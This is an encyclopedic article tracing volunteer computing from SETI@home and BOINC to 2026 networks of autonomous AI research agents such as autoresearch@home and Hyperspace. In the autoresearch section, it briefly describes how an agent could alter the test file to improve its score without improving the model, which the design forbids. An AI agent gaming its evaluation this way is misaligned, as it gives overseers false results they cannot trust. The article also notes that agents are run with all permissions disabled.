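# Volunteer Computing Networks Running Autonomous AI Research Agents

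## Volunteer computing before AI agents

Volunteer computing is research computing on machines whose owners donate spare capacity. The owner installs a program. When the machine has time to spare, the program fetches a calculation from a research project over the internet, runs it and sends back the answer. Scientists have used the method since the 1990s to search for prime numbers and radio signals from other civilisations, and to work out the shapes that proteins take. Since March 2026, volunteers in several projects, including autoresearch@home, have lent a graphics processor (GPU) or the unused part of an AI subscription to an AI research agent. The agent proposes an experiment, writes the code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to try next. Agents that belong to different people share their results and build on them.

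The new projects are modeled on SETI@home and Folding@home and closely resemble them in their use of donated hardware. In the older projects, however, scientists decided what to compute before a volunteer's machine received anything, and most of the methods that kept those projects accurate and safe relied on that.

### From prime numbers to proteins

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, which began in January 1996, was the first volunteer computing project. Its volunteers look for primes that are one less than a power of two, a task that suits scattered home computers because each candidate number is a separate job.

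SETI@home followed on 17 May 1999. It joined the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) by checking recordings from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico for signals of a kind that no known natural source emits. David Gedye, a Berkeley graduate student, came up with the idea in 1995, according to The Ringer (2019). Press coverage brought a surge of volunteers that peaked at about one million active participants, according to *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), the team's account of how it collected and processed its data. Between 2006 and 2020, the number of active computers fell from 350,000 to 140,000. Throughput still rose from about 100 to 600 teraFLOPS (trillion arithmetic operations per second), because processors got faster and, from about 2010, the software could use GPUs. Korpela and colleagues put the project's total computation at roughly 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>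 operations. That figure is probably too high, since even 600 teraFLOPS sustained for all fourteen of those years would produce less than half of it.

Folding@home, which started at Stanford University in October 2000, simulates how proteins fold and move. A processor of the time needed about a day to simulate one nanosecond, so a few microseconds would have taken years. The researchers therefore split the problem into many short simulations that could run independently. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) reports that the project accumulated more than 40,000 participants and 10,000 years of processor time in roughly its first year.

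At first each project wrote its own software for handing out jobs. With SETI@home's early system, volunteers had to install a new version whenever the scientists changed the analysis. In 2002 a Berkeley team under David Anderson, a co-founder of SETI@home, began work on BOINC (the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing), a platform on which any research group can run a project. SETI@home moved to it in 2005. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2019) counted about 30 volunteer projects, most of them on the platform, with 700,000 active devices and an average throughput of 93 petaFLOPS. A project that averaged one petaFLOPS cost its scientists about $100,000 a year, with volunteers paying for their own hardware, electricity and internet connections. Renting the same capacity from Amazon would have cost about $42 million.

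The saving applies only to some kinds of work. Volunteer computing suits tasks that split into many separate jobs, where the number of jobs finished per day matters and the time any one job takes hardly does. Anderson considers it a poor fit for jobs that need extreme amounts of memory or move a lot of data per hour of computing.

Folding@home reached its peak in early 2020, when it began simulating the proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, report that it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months. They estimate its peak at 1.01 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a thousand petaFLOPS), five times the peak of Summit, then the fastest conventional supercomputer. The estimate is cautious because they counted only processors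 that took part in a three-day window and assumed that each performed worse than a graphics card from before 2015.

SETI@home stopped sending out work on 31 March 2020. It still had enough volunteers' computers, but its scientists had fallen far behind in evaluating the results.

### The path of one work unit

A work unit is a fixed piece of computation that a project's server sends to a volunteer's machine. Before SETI@home sent any work units, its scientists chose a band of radio frequencies close to one at which hydrogen emits, reasoning that other astronomers would watch it too and that a deliberate beacon might use it. They also decided which kinds of signal to look for and how strong a signal must be to count. They wrote these choices into a program, which they tested with artificial signals and, long after the project's launch, with a 2016 recording of the Voyager 1 spacecraft, the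 most distant human-made radio source.

Arecibo's recordings were shipped to Berkeley on disk drives. A program there split each recording into 256 narrow frequency bands, then split each band into 107-second work units. Consecutive units in a band overlapped by about 20 seconds. A point in the sky took about 13 seconds to cross the telescope's view, so the overlap ensured that a signal of that length would fall entirely within at least one unit. Anderson, Korpela and colleagues (2025) list nearly two billion units in *SETI@home*, a companion paper on the later analysis.

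The client, the program installed on the volunteer's computer, always initiates contact with the server. It describes the computer's hardware and requests enough jobs to fill its queue. The server sends the jobs, a version of the scientists' program that fits the computer, and a deadline. If no result arrives by the deadline, the server abandons that copy of the job and issues another.

The signal from a transmitter on a moving planet drifts in frequency, much as a siren changes pitch when it passes, and nobody knows the planet's motion in advance. The client therefore corrects the data for each of about 123,000 possible drift rates, splits the corrected data into frequencies at 15 levels of resolution, and looks for features that stand out from the noise. The simplest is a spike, which is power at least 24 times the average noise in a single narrow frequency slot. The client sends back a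 list of these detections, which averaged about six per unit over the whole project.

The server compares the list with the one another volunteer's machine returned for the same unit. If the lists match, it stores the detections in the project's database and grants both volunteers credit. Credit measures the computing a volunteer's machine has done, and one unit of credit represents a day's work by a processor that performs a billion operations per second on a standard test. Public leaderboards ranked people and teams by how much computing they had done. Korpela and colleagues report that some volunteers bought powerful machines with several GPUs just to run SETI@home.

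BOINC lets volunteers choose projects and divide their machine's time among them. They can also mark fields of science that they favour or refuse, and limit hours, disk space and network traffic. Within a project, volunteers have no say over which work unit the server sends or what the program does with it. Some skilled volunteers rewrote SETI@home's program to run faster or to use GPUs, and the team adopted many of their versions. This contributed to the project's engineering, but the faster versions still had to return answers that agreed with everyone else's.

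Folding@home came closer to automating a research decision. To study how the coronavirus's spike protein opens, Zimmerman and colleagues used an algorithm called FAST. It runs a batch of simulations, maps the shapes the protein has taken, ranks them by how likely a new run from each is to yield useful data, and starts the next batch from the highest-ranked ones. A broad selection of the resulting shapes then became starting points for the much larger set of simulations run on volunteers' computers. So a program was already picking the next experiment in 2020, but the researchers had written its rule and set its goal, without involving the volunteers.

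### How BOINC checks the answers

A volunteer's computer may return a wrong answer because it overheats, its owner has run the processor above its rated speed, or one version of the program has a bug. The owner may also fake results to get credit without doing the work. Some results can be checked directly. A physical simulation, for example, should conserve energy. For other calculations, BOINC uses replication. The server sends the same unit to two unrelated computers and accepts the answer if they agree. If they differ, it keeps sending out copies until enough results match or the unit reaches a limit and fails. The number of matching results a project requires is called the quorum.

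Suppose that 5% of the machines belong to people who have agreed to return the same false answer, and that the server picks two machines at random for each unit. The chance that both belong to the colluders is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so a false answer passes the first comparison in about one of every 400 units. This protection doubles the computation.

The full risk is somewhat higher, because a disagreement leads to a third copy. In 9.5% of units (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), one colluder is paired with one honest machine, and one time in twenty the third copy also goes to a colluder. That adds 0.475%, for a total of about 0.73%. The risk rises sharply with the share of colluders. If they ran 30% of the machines, they would receive both initial copies 9% of the time and, counting third copies, determine the result of more than a fifth of all units. BOINC will not send two copies of a unit to the same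 volunteer, so a person with many computers on one account cannot fill a quorum alone, but this rule alone does not stop someone who opens several accounts.

Replication is less effective at catching cheats when nearly every job has the same answer. Most candidates in a search for primes are not prime, so a cheat who always reports "not prime" will usually match the honest volunteers and receive credit. Projects can prevent this by having the program also return intermediate values from the calculation, which a machine that skipped the work could not supply.

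The great majority of machines are reliable, so computing everything twice wastes a lot of computing power. BOINC reduces this waste through adaptive replication. For each machine, and for each version of the program on it, the server counts how many results in a row have passed comparison. Once the count passes a threshold, the server starts sending that machine some units that no other machine repeats, and the share it still checks falls towards zero as the count grows. At SETI@home, a machine that failed a check became untrusted again until it had passed enough new checks. Adaptive replication reduced the share of SETI@home's effective computing power used for checking from half to a few percent.

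A volunteer can still cheat under this scheme by earning the server's trust and then submitting false results. If the server rechecks one in twenty units from a trusted machine, it will accept 19 false results, on average, before a check catches one. Anderson maintains that the overall error rate can stay low even with malicious volunteers, and a few false detections among billions would hardly matter to a project like SETI@home.

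Checking whether two answers agree can also be difficult. Processors and mathematical libraries round the last digits of numbers differently, and these differences accumulate over a long calculation. SETI@home allowed for this by treating two reports of a signal as matching if their frequencies were within 0.1 Hz of each other and their powers within 1%. Such tolerances do not work for many physical simulations, because a tiny early difference grows until two correct runs no longer resemble each other. For these, BOINC sorts machines into classes that produce identical results, either by operating system and processor maker or, more finely, by processor model. Once one machine has received a unit, BOINC sends further copies only to machines in the same class. If the GPU and CPU versions of a program give valid answers that cannot be compared, a project can also require all copies of a unit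 to use the same version.

These checks work because each work unit has one right answer, or a narrow range of them, that any properly working machine will reproduce. Two research agents that start from the same program will rarely try the same change, so their findings have to be checked in other ways.

### What protects the volunteer

Volunteers also take a risk, because they run a stranger's program on their own computers. BOINC's main defence is code signing. Before releasing a program, the project computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file is altered, and encrypts the hash with a private key. The client can then check that the files it has downloaded are the ones the project signed. Anderson recommends keeping the key on a computer that is never connected to a network and carrying files to it by hand, for example on a USB stick. An intruder who takes over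 the project's server then cannot sign an altered program, and so cannot use BOINC to spread malware to the volunteers.

Other limits apply in addition to the signature. On Windows and Mac machines, the client runs jobs under a separate account that cannot read or change the owner's files. Each job has a limit on computation and disk space, which stops a faulty program from running forever. Most jobs run at the lowest priority so that the owner's work comes first, and a phone computes only while plugged in and fully charged. Some projects run their programs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one.

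The signature covers program files but not input data. Some projects send a complete virtual machine as input data, and an intruder on the server could replace it with another. Anderson considers this danger small because the virtual machine is sealed and can reach only its own input and output files. The signature shows where the code came from but not whether the program is good, so volunteers still have to trust the scientists who wrote it.

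Signing code by hand on an offline computer is practical only because the code changes slowly. SETI@home had two applications, in 86 versions for different kinds of machine. If an agent rewrote its experiment every few minutes, nobody would have time to sign each version this way.

### Judging twelve billion detections

Volunteers' computers carried out only the first stage of SETI@home's analysis. They produced 12.1 billion detections, practically all of which came from random noise or from interference such as radar and broadcasting. *Candidate Identification and Interference Removal in SETI@home* (Korpela, Cobb and colleagues, 2011) had already reported the same of the 4.2 billion detections collected by then. An extraterrestrial transmitter would appear as a group of detections from one point in the sky, at compatible frequencies, perhaps years apart. Finding such groups required searching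 all the detections together, which the scientists did themselves.

Their first program for it took years to run, so they could not improve it through repeated trials. In 2016 they began a redesign, aiming for a complete run in about a day, and they came close. Anderson and colleagues report 15 hours to remove interference on a machine with 56 processors, and 1.6 days to find and score the groups on 2,000 processors of a German cluster. The team still had to work out the right algorithm as it went along. Anderson told Local News Matters that "it was all trial and error" and that they repeated the process hundreds of times over two years.

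To test a given version, the team planted artificial signals, called birdies, among the real detections and checked where they ranked. They tried using a neural network to set the weights in the scoring formula, but the weights worked well only on the birdies in the training set, so the team instead used seven simple scores and examined the top-ranked detections under each. In the final test, which used 3,000 birdies, at least 80% of those above a certain strength ranked high enough for a person to have noticed them. That strength varied with the type of signal. The birdies imitated only continuous signals, so for pulsed signals the scientists had to look at the top of the list and judge whether it seemed sensible.

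The final run left about 20 million candidate groups, and people reviewed the results from there. Experts could inspect only about 1,000 groups, and many of the top-ranking ones were interference or noise that the software had missed. Arecibo had collapsed in December 2020, so the FAST telescope in China was the only instrument sensitive enough to check the remaining candidates. The team received 23 hours of observing time there, enough for 92 targets at 15 minutes each. Press reports such as KTVU's *UC Berkeley scientists focus on 100 radio signals* round the number up to 100.

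Volunteers' machines normally returned their work units within weeks, but detections from 2006, the first year of recordings used in the final analysis, were not evaluated for more than a decade. This backlog was one reason the project stopped sending out work in March 2020. The SETI Institute's *SETI@home Going into Hibernation* reports the Berkeley team's explanation that it had analysed all the data it needed for the time being, and that managing the volunteers' machines took labour it now wanted for the remaining analysis. The results appeared in 2025. By then the team had observed 80 of the 92 targets with FAST, and no search for extraterrestrial intelligence had yet found a signal that could be detected again.

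## How volunteer networks of research agents work

Volunteer networks such as autoresearch@home and Hyperspace link many AI agents that work in the same way as autoresearch, which AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. In autoresearch, an agent runs experiments to improve a small language model. Each experiment takes about five minutes, and a program scores it as soon as it ends. The agent uses the scores to decide what to try next. This evaluation is much faster than in SETI@home, where some detections waited more than a decade for scientists to evaluate them.

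### The autoresearch loop

Karpathy (2026) built *autoresearch* around three files. The file prepare.py downloads the training text and contains the test that scores each model. The agent must not edit this file, because it could change the test to get a better score without improving the model. The agent edits train.py, which contains the model and its training procedure, and may change anything there, from the model's size to how fast it learns. The human edits program.md, a page of plain-language instructions to the agent.

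According to Kahn's *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026), those instructions cover what the agent should do, what it must not change, and when it should stop and report. Karpathy deliberately kept the default version short. Users are meant to refine it over time to find the wording that produces the fastest research progress, without editing the code themselves.

The score is the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text held back from its training, so lower is better. Autoresearch measures it in bits per byte (val_bpb). A model that guessed evenly among all 256 possible bytes would score 8, and one that always gave the correct next byte a probability of one half would score 1. Language models usually predict chunks of several bytes at a time, and measuring per byte allows a fair comparison between models that use chunks of different sizes. In one overnight run that VentureBeat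 describes, Karpathy's agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in 126 experiments, a drop of about 2.8%.

In each experiment, the agent reads the current code and the record of earlier attempts, picks a change and edits train.py. The program then trains a model for exactly five minutes, not counting startup time, and computes the score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent saves the new version in git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Otherwise it restores the old version. In both cases it then moves on to the next idea. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

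Because the limit is on time rather than training steps, the agent is searching for efficient training. A bigger model may learn more from each step, but it completes fewer steps in five minutes. The best compromise depends on the GPU, so the best script on one machine may not be the best on another, and Karpathy warns that results from different hardware are not comparable. This doesn't matter for one person with one GPU, but it is a problem for a network of volunteers, because the same script will score better on a faster machine.

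To start, the user opens a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex in the program's folder and asks it to read program.md. Karpathy tells the user to "disable all permissions", presumably so that the agent does not stop overnight to ask for approval. BOINC, by contrast, restricts even programs that scientists have signed.

As released, autoresearch runs a single agent along a single line of changes. In a post that Blockchain News' *Autoresearch Breakthrough* (2026) dates to 8 March, Karpathy wrote that the next version had to be "asynchronously massively collaborative for agents (think: SETI@home style)". A longer excerpt in the blogger adlrocha's *Auto-research* gives the aim as imitating a community of researchers instead of one PhD student. Asynchronous agents need not work in step with one another, which suits volunteers whose machines join and leave the network.

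### A shared baseline

The company Ensue launched autoresearch@home the same month. A volunteer needs a GPU and an AI agent, and joins by telling the agent in one short prompt to read and follow the project's online instructions. The agent downloads the code, connects to the network's shared memory and asks the volunteer to confirm by email that they are a real person. People without a suitable GPU can rent one, which means they donate money rather than spare capacity. One of the developers rented one for a day for about the price of lunch.

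The shared memory is a store of results and ideas that runs on Ensue's own service. Austin Baggio, a co-founder of Ensue, describes a cycle that begins when an agent reads the network's current best result from this store. The agent can also look through earlier experiments, including failures, before it proposes a change. It then claims the experiment to keep other agents from working on the same idea. Webfuse's *Autoresearch Ecosystem Index* lists claiming among the features that the project added to Karpathy's code. The agent edits train.py, trains for five minutes on the volunteer's GPU and publishes the score and the code. If the score beats the network's best, the new script becomes the baseline for every other agent.

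Agents working at the same time can find different improvements to the same baseline, a complication that doesn't arise with a single agent. Suppose the baseline scores 0.980. One agent lowers this to 0.975 with a smaller batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment), while another gets 0.977 with a different learning rate. Only the smaller batch size becomes part of the new baseline. Adding the new learning rate may improve the score further, or the two changes may cancel out, and only another run can show which. The shared memory keeps the learning rate result, which would be lost if the network stored only the winning script, so any agent can return to it.

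The baseline contest favours fast GPUs, so a slow machine is unlikely to set a record. The developers say other agents can still read about what it tried and test the idea on a faster GPU. One team member ran the program on an old gaming PC and reported that it found new strategies.

The agents' scores and ideas go to Ensue's service, while their code goes to GitHub. In the project's first days, at least one visitor who followed the links from results to code found that the pages did not exist. Those links need to work because anyone repeating an experiment needs the agent's exact changes to the code.

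The most commonly cited figure for the network's size is more than 80 agents and 2,300 experiments in four days. *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents*, a condensed repost by the blog Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, gives this figure second-hand and supports it only with a link to the project's results page. The repost also credits Karpathy's own two-day run with 276 experiments and 29 improvements, while Kahn reports 700 experiments and 20 improvements, so the repost's numbers are best treated as rough.

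Even if they are right, the amount of computing was modest. At five minutes each, 2,300 experiments take about 192 hours of GPU time, which two GPUs running continuously could supply in four days. The average was fewer than 30 experiments per agent, or about two and a half hours of training. Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing mentions one agent that ran 188 experiments in a day. Another proposed 5,895 hypotheses that nobody tested. A single GPU would need about 20 days to test them, so the agents were producing ideas far faster than the network could try them.

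The same repost describes agents taking on different roles without being assigned them. Some mostly ran experiments, while others checked results, did statistics or summarised the others' findings. One ran the training 100 times with different random starting points to measure how much the score varies by chance. If the account is accurate, the agents chose which work to repeat, whereas in a BOINC project the server sets how many machines repeat each calculation.

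Similar projects also keep their records in one place. The software package modelswarm stores experiments in a GitHub repository and uses a central server for its list of agents, experiment queue and discussion forum. In researchcloud's *Multiplayer autoresearch*, the operator's servers store the research brief and results log and check the results. Agents work on problems such as factoring large numbers faster, and each result that passes the check is permanently recorded under the volunteer's name. Volunteers join much as they do in autoresearch@home, by telling an agent to read a web page and follow its instructions. Each agent interprets those instructions for itself, so volunteers have no assurance about what will run on their machines, unlike with a signed BOINC program.

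### Sharing results without a central server

Hyperspace, a company led by Varun Mathur, had agents running the night of Karpathy's post. Its network is peer to peer, so volunteers' machines (nodes) pass messages directly to one another and no server hands out work. Nodes can range from a browser tab on a laptop to an H100, a data-centre GPU.

adlrocha reproduces Mathur's description of what each agent does. It starts with a tiny two-layer model and records its loss. It reads messages about what other agents have found, and a language model suggests a change, perhaps one that worked for someone else with a twist added. The agent trains for two minutes on an ordinary processor or five on a GPU, then saves the full results to its own section of a GitHub archive. If the loss improved, it also announces the result to the network. The other agents are free to copy the change, adapt it or ignore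 it. They have no common baseline of the sort that autoresearch@home imposes.

According to Hyperspace's *AGI* (2026), the project's public description, a result spreads in three ways. Each node that receives the announcement passes it to its neighbours, so it reaches other nodes in about a second. The leaderboards show the result in about two minutes, and the GitHub archive, which is for both people and agents, includes it in about five.

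Each node keeps its own copy of a leaderboard, with no master copy, and merges it with the copies that other nodes send. The merge uses a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a way of storing data so that all copies end up the same, whatever order the updates arrive in. For example, if one node lists an agent's best loss as 2.8 and another lists it as 2.5, both keep the lower number after they exchange copies. Receiving the same update twice changes nothing. The merge ensures that the nodes agree on which scores the agents have reported, but it does not check whether those scores are true.

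Hyperspace's agents also write papers on their findings once they have run enough experiments, and other agents score each paper from 1 to 10. The network labels papers that score 8 or more as breakthroughs and feeds them back to the agents as material for new hypotheses. The agents' opinions of one another's work therefore partly determine what the network builds on, whereas in autoresearch@home the baseline depends only on the loss.

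Besides researching language models, agents work on ranking search results, testing stock-trading strategies and writing small software tools, among other things. Each field has its own score. Nodes earn points for staying online and for work such as research, storing data and running AI models for other users. A volunteer can also let agents reach websites through the volunteer's home internet connection, so the traffic appears to come from that address. Separate computing puzzles test whether nodes have the hardware they report. In one trial, 32 nodes trained a single model together.

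Hyperspace describes the network as having no central server. This is true of how agents choose experiments and exchange results, but other parts are centralised. A new node finds the network through one of six fixed entry points, and agents reach the GitHub archive through a gateway that checks their identity. The company also writes the program that volunteers install, and it released 96 versions between 1 March and 17 April, an average of two a day. Signing each release offline by hand, as Anderson recommends, would be hard at that pace.

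### How large was Hyperspace?

The network's size is hard to establish because the company's own figures conflict. An early version of the description in Hyperspace's *AGI* reports that 35 agents ran 333 experiments on the first night, 8–9 March, a count that VentureBeat repeats. But the accompanying table lists 564 runs for the top agent alone. The table may cover a longer period than the night it is supposed to summarise.

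The best-known story from that night has a similar flaw. One agent found that Kaiming initialisation, a standard method for setting a model's starting values, cut its loss by 21%, and 23 other agents reportedly adopted it within hours. But the same report lists 23 trials of Kaiming initialisation in total, so the figure may count experiments rather than agents. If that total includes the first agent's trial, at most 22 other agents can have adopted the method.

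A larger discrepancy appears in the sample of network data that Hyperspace published to show what its hourly reports contain. In the early version, the sample is timestamped 5:00 on 11 March 2026 and gives totals of 67 agents and 1,369 experiments. In the April version, the timestamp is the same, but the totals are 660 agents and 27,247 experiments. The breakdown below the totals still lists 1,369 machine-learning runs, 13 search runs and no finance runs, which add up to 1,382. Most likely someone pasted April's totals into the March sample, since the April text gives the same two numbers as the current size of the network. The larger figures may be correct for April, but the sample does not support them.

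In a proposed rewrite of the description, Hyperspace gave a third count, 194 agents with 646 branches, where a branch is one agent's record in one field of research. The draft also warned that some agents had tested trading strategies on randomly generated prices, and that many of the "discoveries" were already well known in finance. The April version has neither the count nor the warnings. The company's slogan refers to thousands of agents, well above any of these counts.

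The leaderboard also ranks results from different hardware together. In the table from the first night, the leader trained on an H100 and reached a loss of 0.9966, while the next three used ordinary processors and got no lower than 2.5. Karpathy's warning about comparing machines applies here, because the ranking probably reflects access to the H100 more than the quality of the ideas.

### Merging models as well as findings

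Agents in autoresearch@home and Hyperspace's research program exchange code and findings, but each machine trains its own model. MAGNET, a design from the company Holo Studio, would also combine the models. *MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026) describes a network in which each node runs its own research loop. The node examines the errors of its best model so far, devises three to eight ways to fix them, and tests many settings for each. It keeps the best model, records what it has learned, and starts again, stopping when several rounds in a row bring almost no improvement.

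The node then submits its model and notes to the network. Nodes take turns leading a merge, which moves a shared model towards the submitted ones, giving more weight to those that did better in evaluation. In principle, merging a model trained on medicine and another trained on law could give the shared model some ability in both.

Kim and Park state that they have designed MAGNET's method for merging models but not validated it by experiment. They tested the research loop on three of their company's own projects: classifying unsafe videos, predicting cryptocurrency prices and tuning a small language model. The first two produced models built from decision trees, which have no common set of internal numbers to average, so they could not have tested the merging. The tests are evidence that one company could automate some of its own research, but no volunteers took part, and the network is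 still a plan.

### Donating AI quota

MAGNET's reward scheme heavily favors nodes that provide access to a good AI model. A node that provides a Claude session to direct the research earns three times as much as one that provides a GPU, and ten times as much as one with only an ordinary processor. The comparison is not exact, because Claude nodes also help with training and storage.

A research agent needs a capable language model to plan experiments and computing power to run them. Volunteers in autoresearch@home supply both by bringing their own agent and GPU. Many AI subscribers have no GPU to offer but do not use their full quota. SCIENCE@home and a scheme from the software company Imbue rely on this unused quota instead of processor time.

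According to Imbue's *Use your unused Claude tokens for good* (2026), a Claude subscription limits use over a week and over a five-hour window that opens with the customer's first prompt. Any quota left when a window closes is lost. Imbue estimates that 40% of a typical day's five-hour quota expires this way, but doesn't explain how it arrived at the number. Not all of that quota could be donated, because heavy use in every window could exhaust the weekly limit.

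Imbue's software checks the subscription every ten minutes and starts an agent only if there is quota to spare. By default, the owner must have used less than 80% of the current five-hour window. Weekly use must also be below a limit that starts about 30% under an even pace and rises to meet it by the end of the week. An owner who has used half the weekly quota by midweek is on the even pace and therefore over the limit, so the software doesn't start an agent. The limit loosens as the week runs out and the owner has less time to use the remaining quota.

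The first user was an Imbue engineer, who used the agent to find and fix faulty tests in the company's code. In a day it produced nine sets of changes that the company accepted. The scientific version was still in preparation when Imbue updated its announcement on 9 July 2026. The company was working with Dr. Sinnott-Armstrong of the Fred Hutch Cancer Center on ready-made instructions that would let people donate expiring quota to genetics research with a single command. It was also looking for other research projects to sponsor.

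When a volunteer donates quota, the language model runs in the AI company's data centre, and the volunteer's computer only has to start the agent and carry out its commands. This suits research that consists of reading, writing code or analysing modest amounts of data. It does not help with an experiment that needs hours on a GPU, unless someone else provides the GPU.

Lending quota also involves a third party, because the volunteer uses the AI company's equipment instead of their own. The company may have set its price assuming that many customers would leave part of their allowance unused. The donation also depends on the company's limits, which it can change.

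Hyperspace lets a small group of users join their machines into a private cluster and pool their paid access to outside AI services. Each member has a spending limit.

### Which projects were still active in late 2026?

Most of the dated evidence comes from spring. The published totals for autoresearch@home cover only its first four days. Hyperspace was still changing its code on 23 April, but Beam's *hyperspaceai/agi*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, later classed the repository as "stalling", with no new commit for 28 days. The agents may still have been running during that time. Imbue's scheme was active in July, but its donation feature was not ready. researchcloud advertises current challenges without dates. It is unclear whether any of these networks was still running experiments at the end of 2026. The table below compares their designs as their makers described them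 between March and July.

| | What volunteers donate | Who picks the next task | Where results go | What is centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BOINC project** | Spare processor and GPU time | Scientists, through the project's server | The project's database | The server, the research program and the key that signs it |
| **autoresearch@home** | GPU time and the use of an AI agent | Each volunteer's agent, starting from the network's best script | Ensue's shared memory, with code on GitHub | The shared memory, the baseline and the test |
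| **Hyperspace** | Processor or GPU time; optionally storage and an internet connection | Each agent, drawing on what others report | Copies on the nodes and an archive on GitHub | The entry points, the archive and the company's program |
| **Imbue's quota scheme** | Unused Claude quota | The agent, within instructions written for the project | Imbue's code repository in the first trial | The AI model, the quota rules and the project's instructions |

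## Four views of what these networks could become

The volunteer networks of early 2026 were small, so people mostly argue about what a much larger one could do. Some expect it to compete with the leading AI companies, while others expect it to stay marginal. Some fear that governments could not supervise it. Others think large populations of research agents are coming in any case and want to design the rules they will work under.

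Not all of these people are writing about volunteers. Several discuss decentralised training, in which many contributors' machines train a single model over the internet instead of running separate experiments. Their arguments do not always apply to agent research networks.

### Open networks could rival the leading labs

Karpathy made the case for a volunteer network in a podcast interview with Sarah Guo, No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026). His argument starts from the fact that finding a change that lowers a model's loss may take thousands of failed attempts, while checking it takes only one run of the changed script. His example is someone who tries 10,000 ideas and submits the one that worked. At autoresearch's five minutes per experiment, that search takes 833 GPU hours, or about five weeks on one GPU. Checking the result takes five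 minutes, or an hour for a dozen runs to rule out luck.

Karpathy imagines a large pool of untrusted workers who search and a pool of trusted workers who verify. The searchers do not have to be trusted because checking a result takes little computing, and someone else can expose a false result by running the code. SETI@home, by contrast, had to repeat the whole calculation to check a work unit.

In the No Priors interview, Karpathy compares this design to a blockchain, a public record that strangers extend by doing large amounts of computation. Changes to the training code take the place of blocks and build on one another. The computation goes into experiments to find a change that works, and the only reward so far is a place on the leaderboard. Karpathy does not want to push the comparison too far. He also raises a security problem, since verifiers have to run code from strangers, which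 is dangerous unless the system isolates it.

Karpathy argued that the leading labs have a great deal of trusted computing power, but that the rest of the world has much more that is untrusted. If such a system worked, a swarm of agents using this untrusted power could, in his words, "potentially even run circles around frontier labs". Scattered home computers are poorly suited to training one large model, because they would have to exchange data constantly over slow connections, but separate five-minute experiments avoid this problem.

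Karpathy cited Folding@home as a project of the same kind, where a low-energy shape for a protein is hard to find but easy to verify. The comparison is loose, since Folding@home mainly simulated how proteins move rather than searching for a single best answer. The description "hard to find but easy to verify" fits autoresearch better.

Karpathy also says that the argument applies only to research that a program can score. Faster GPU code is an ideal target because the new code must behave exactly like the old code except for its speed. In a post that Kahn quotes, Karpathy extends the claim to any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient substitute, such as the performance of a smaller model.

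Sharing work between agents could help research in ways that extra hardware alone would not. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that human scientists build on one another's partial results and failed attempts over long periods, while most AI research agents work in isolation. They built EinsteinArena, a platform for open research, so that agents could work more like a scientific community.

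Supporters of open research also want to spread power over AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026) objects that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who can work on the most advanced systems and which research they may do. One example is a policy that let Anthropic silently worsen its model's answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski complains that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision.

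Konwinski cites the internet as a precedent for openness. Telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to close it, but the people who designed its protocols, and later the web, let anyone build on them without asking permission. Konwinski expects openness to help with safety too, because more researchers could find mistakes, as happened in medicine and aviation.

Konwinski's proposed remedy is a research commons, not a network of volunteers' agents. It would have public and philanthropic money, top researchers and very large computing resources, though he concedes that its budget would not match those of the biggest labs. Having less money might push its researchers towards methods that the labs overlook. This hope is more modest than Karpathy's, because a commons could keep independent researchers at the frontier without outperforming anyone.

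Karpathy shares some of the unease about power. Employees of a leading lab have a large financial interest in it, feel pressure over what they say, and may have little influence when the stakes are highest. On No Priors, Karpathy described warning OpenAI's researchers that if they succeeded, they would all be out of a job, having built automation for the chief executive or the board. But Karpathy also worries that people outside the labs lose touch with what is coming because the labs are opaque.

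Two companies that work on decentralised AI make related arguments. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026), a research engineer at Prime Intellect, calls for part of the work on self-improving AI to happen in public. The big labs say AI will soon train its successors without human help, and Bakouch wants outsiders to be able to test that. The talk concerns research agents, but they ran on the company's own cluster. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) write about training. They warn that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier" and propose splitting a model into blocks small enough for home GPUs to train.

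### The networks will stay marginal

Sceptics doubt that the agents are doing much research. Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch had rediscovered part of AutoML, methods that big labs have used for years to automate the search for better model designs and settings. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker. AutoML typically relies on random variation or imitates evolution, while a language model can read papers, learn from earlier experiments and write any code.

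An agent that can write any code may still spend its time adjusting settings. Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench* compared coding agents with people on the same problems in training small language models. The agents made 9.3% as much progress as the people did. They used most of their computing power to adjust settings such as the learning rate and seldom tried new algorithms. Some often reasoned about changing the algorithm but tended to avoid it.

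Bakouch supports open research but reports something similar. Prime Intellect entered agents in a public contest to train a small model to a target loss in as few steps as possible, mainly by changing the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model during training. The agents beat the human record by about 2%. Bakouch had hoped for an entirely new optimizer, but the agents combined and slightly improved methods from existing papers. They used models from the first half of 2026, so agents with newer models may do better.

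A second doubt is whether small gains matter for large models. Some of the gains from one of Karpathy's sessions did not reappear in the next, and adlrocha quotes Karpathy calling them "fragile". Even a gain that holds up on a small model may disappear on a large one. According to Bakouch, people in the contest's own community often say that its winning methods may not work on large models.

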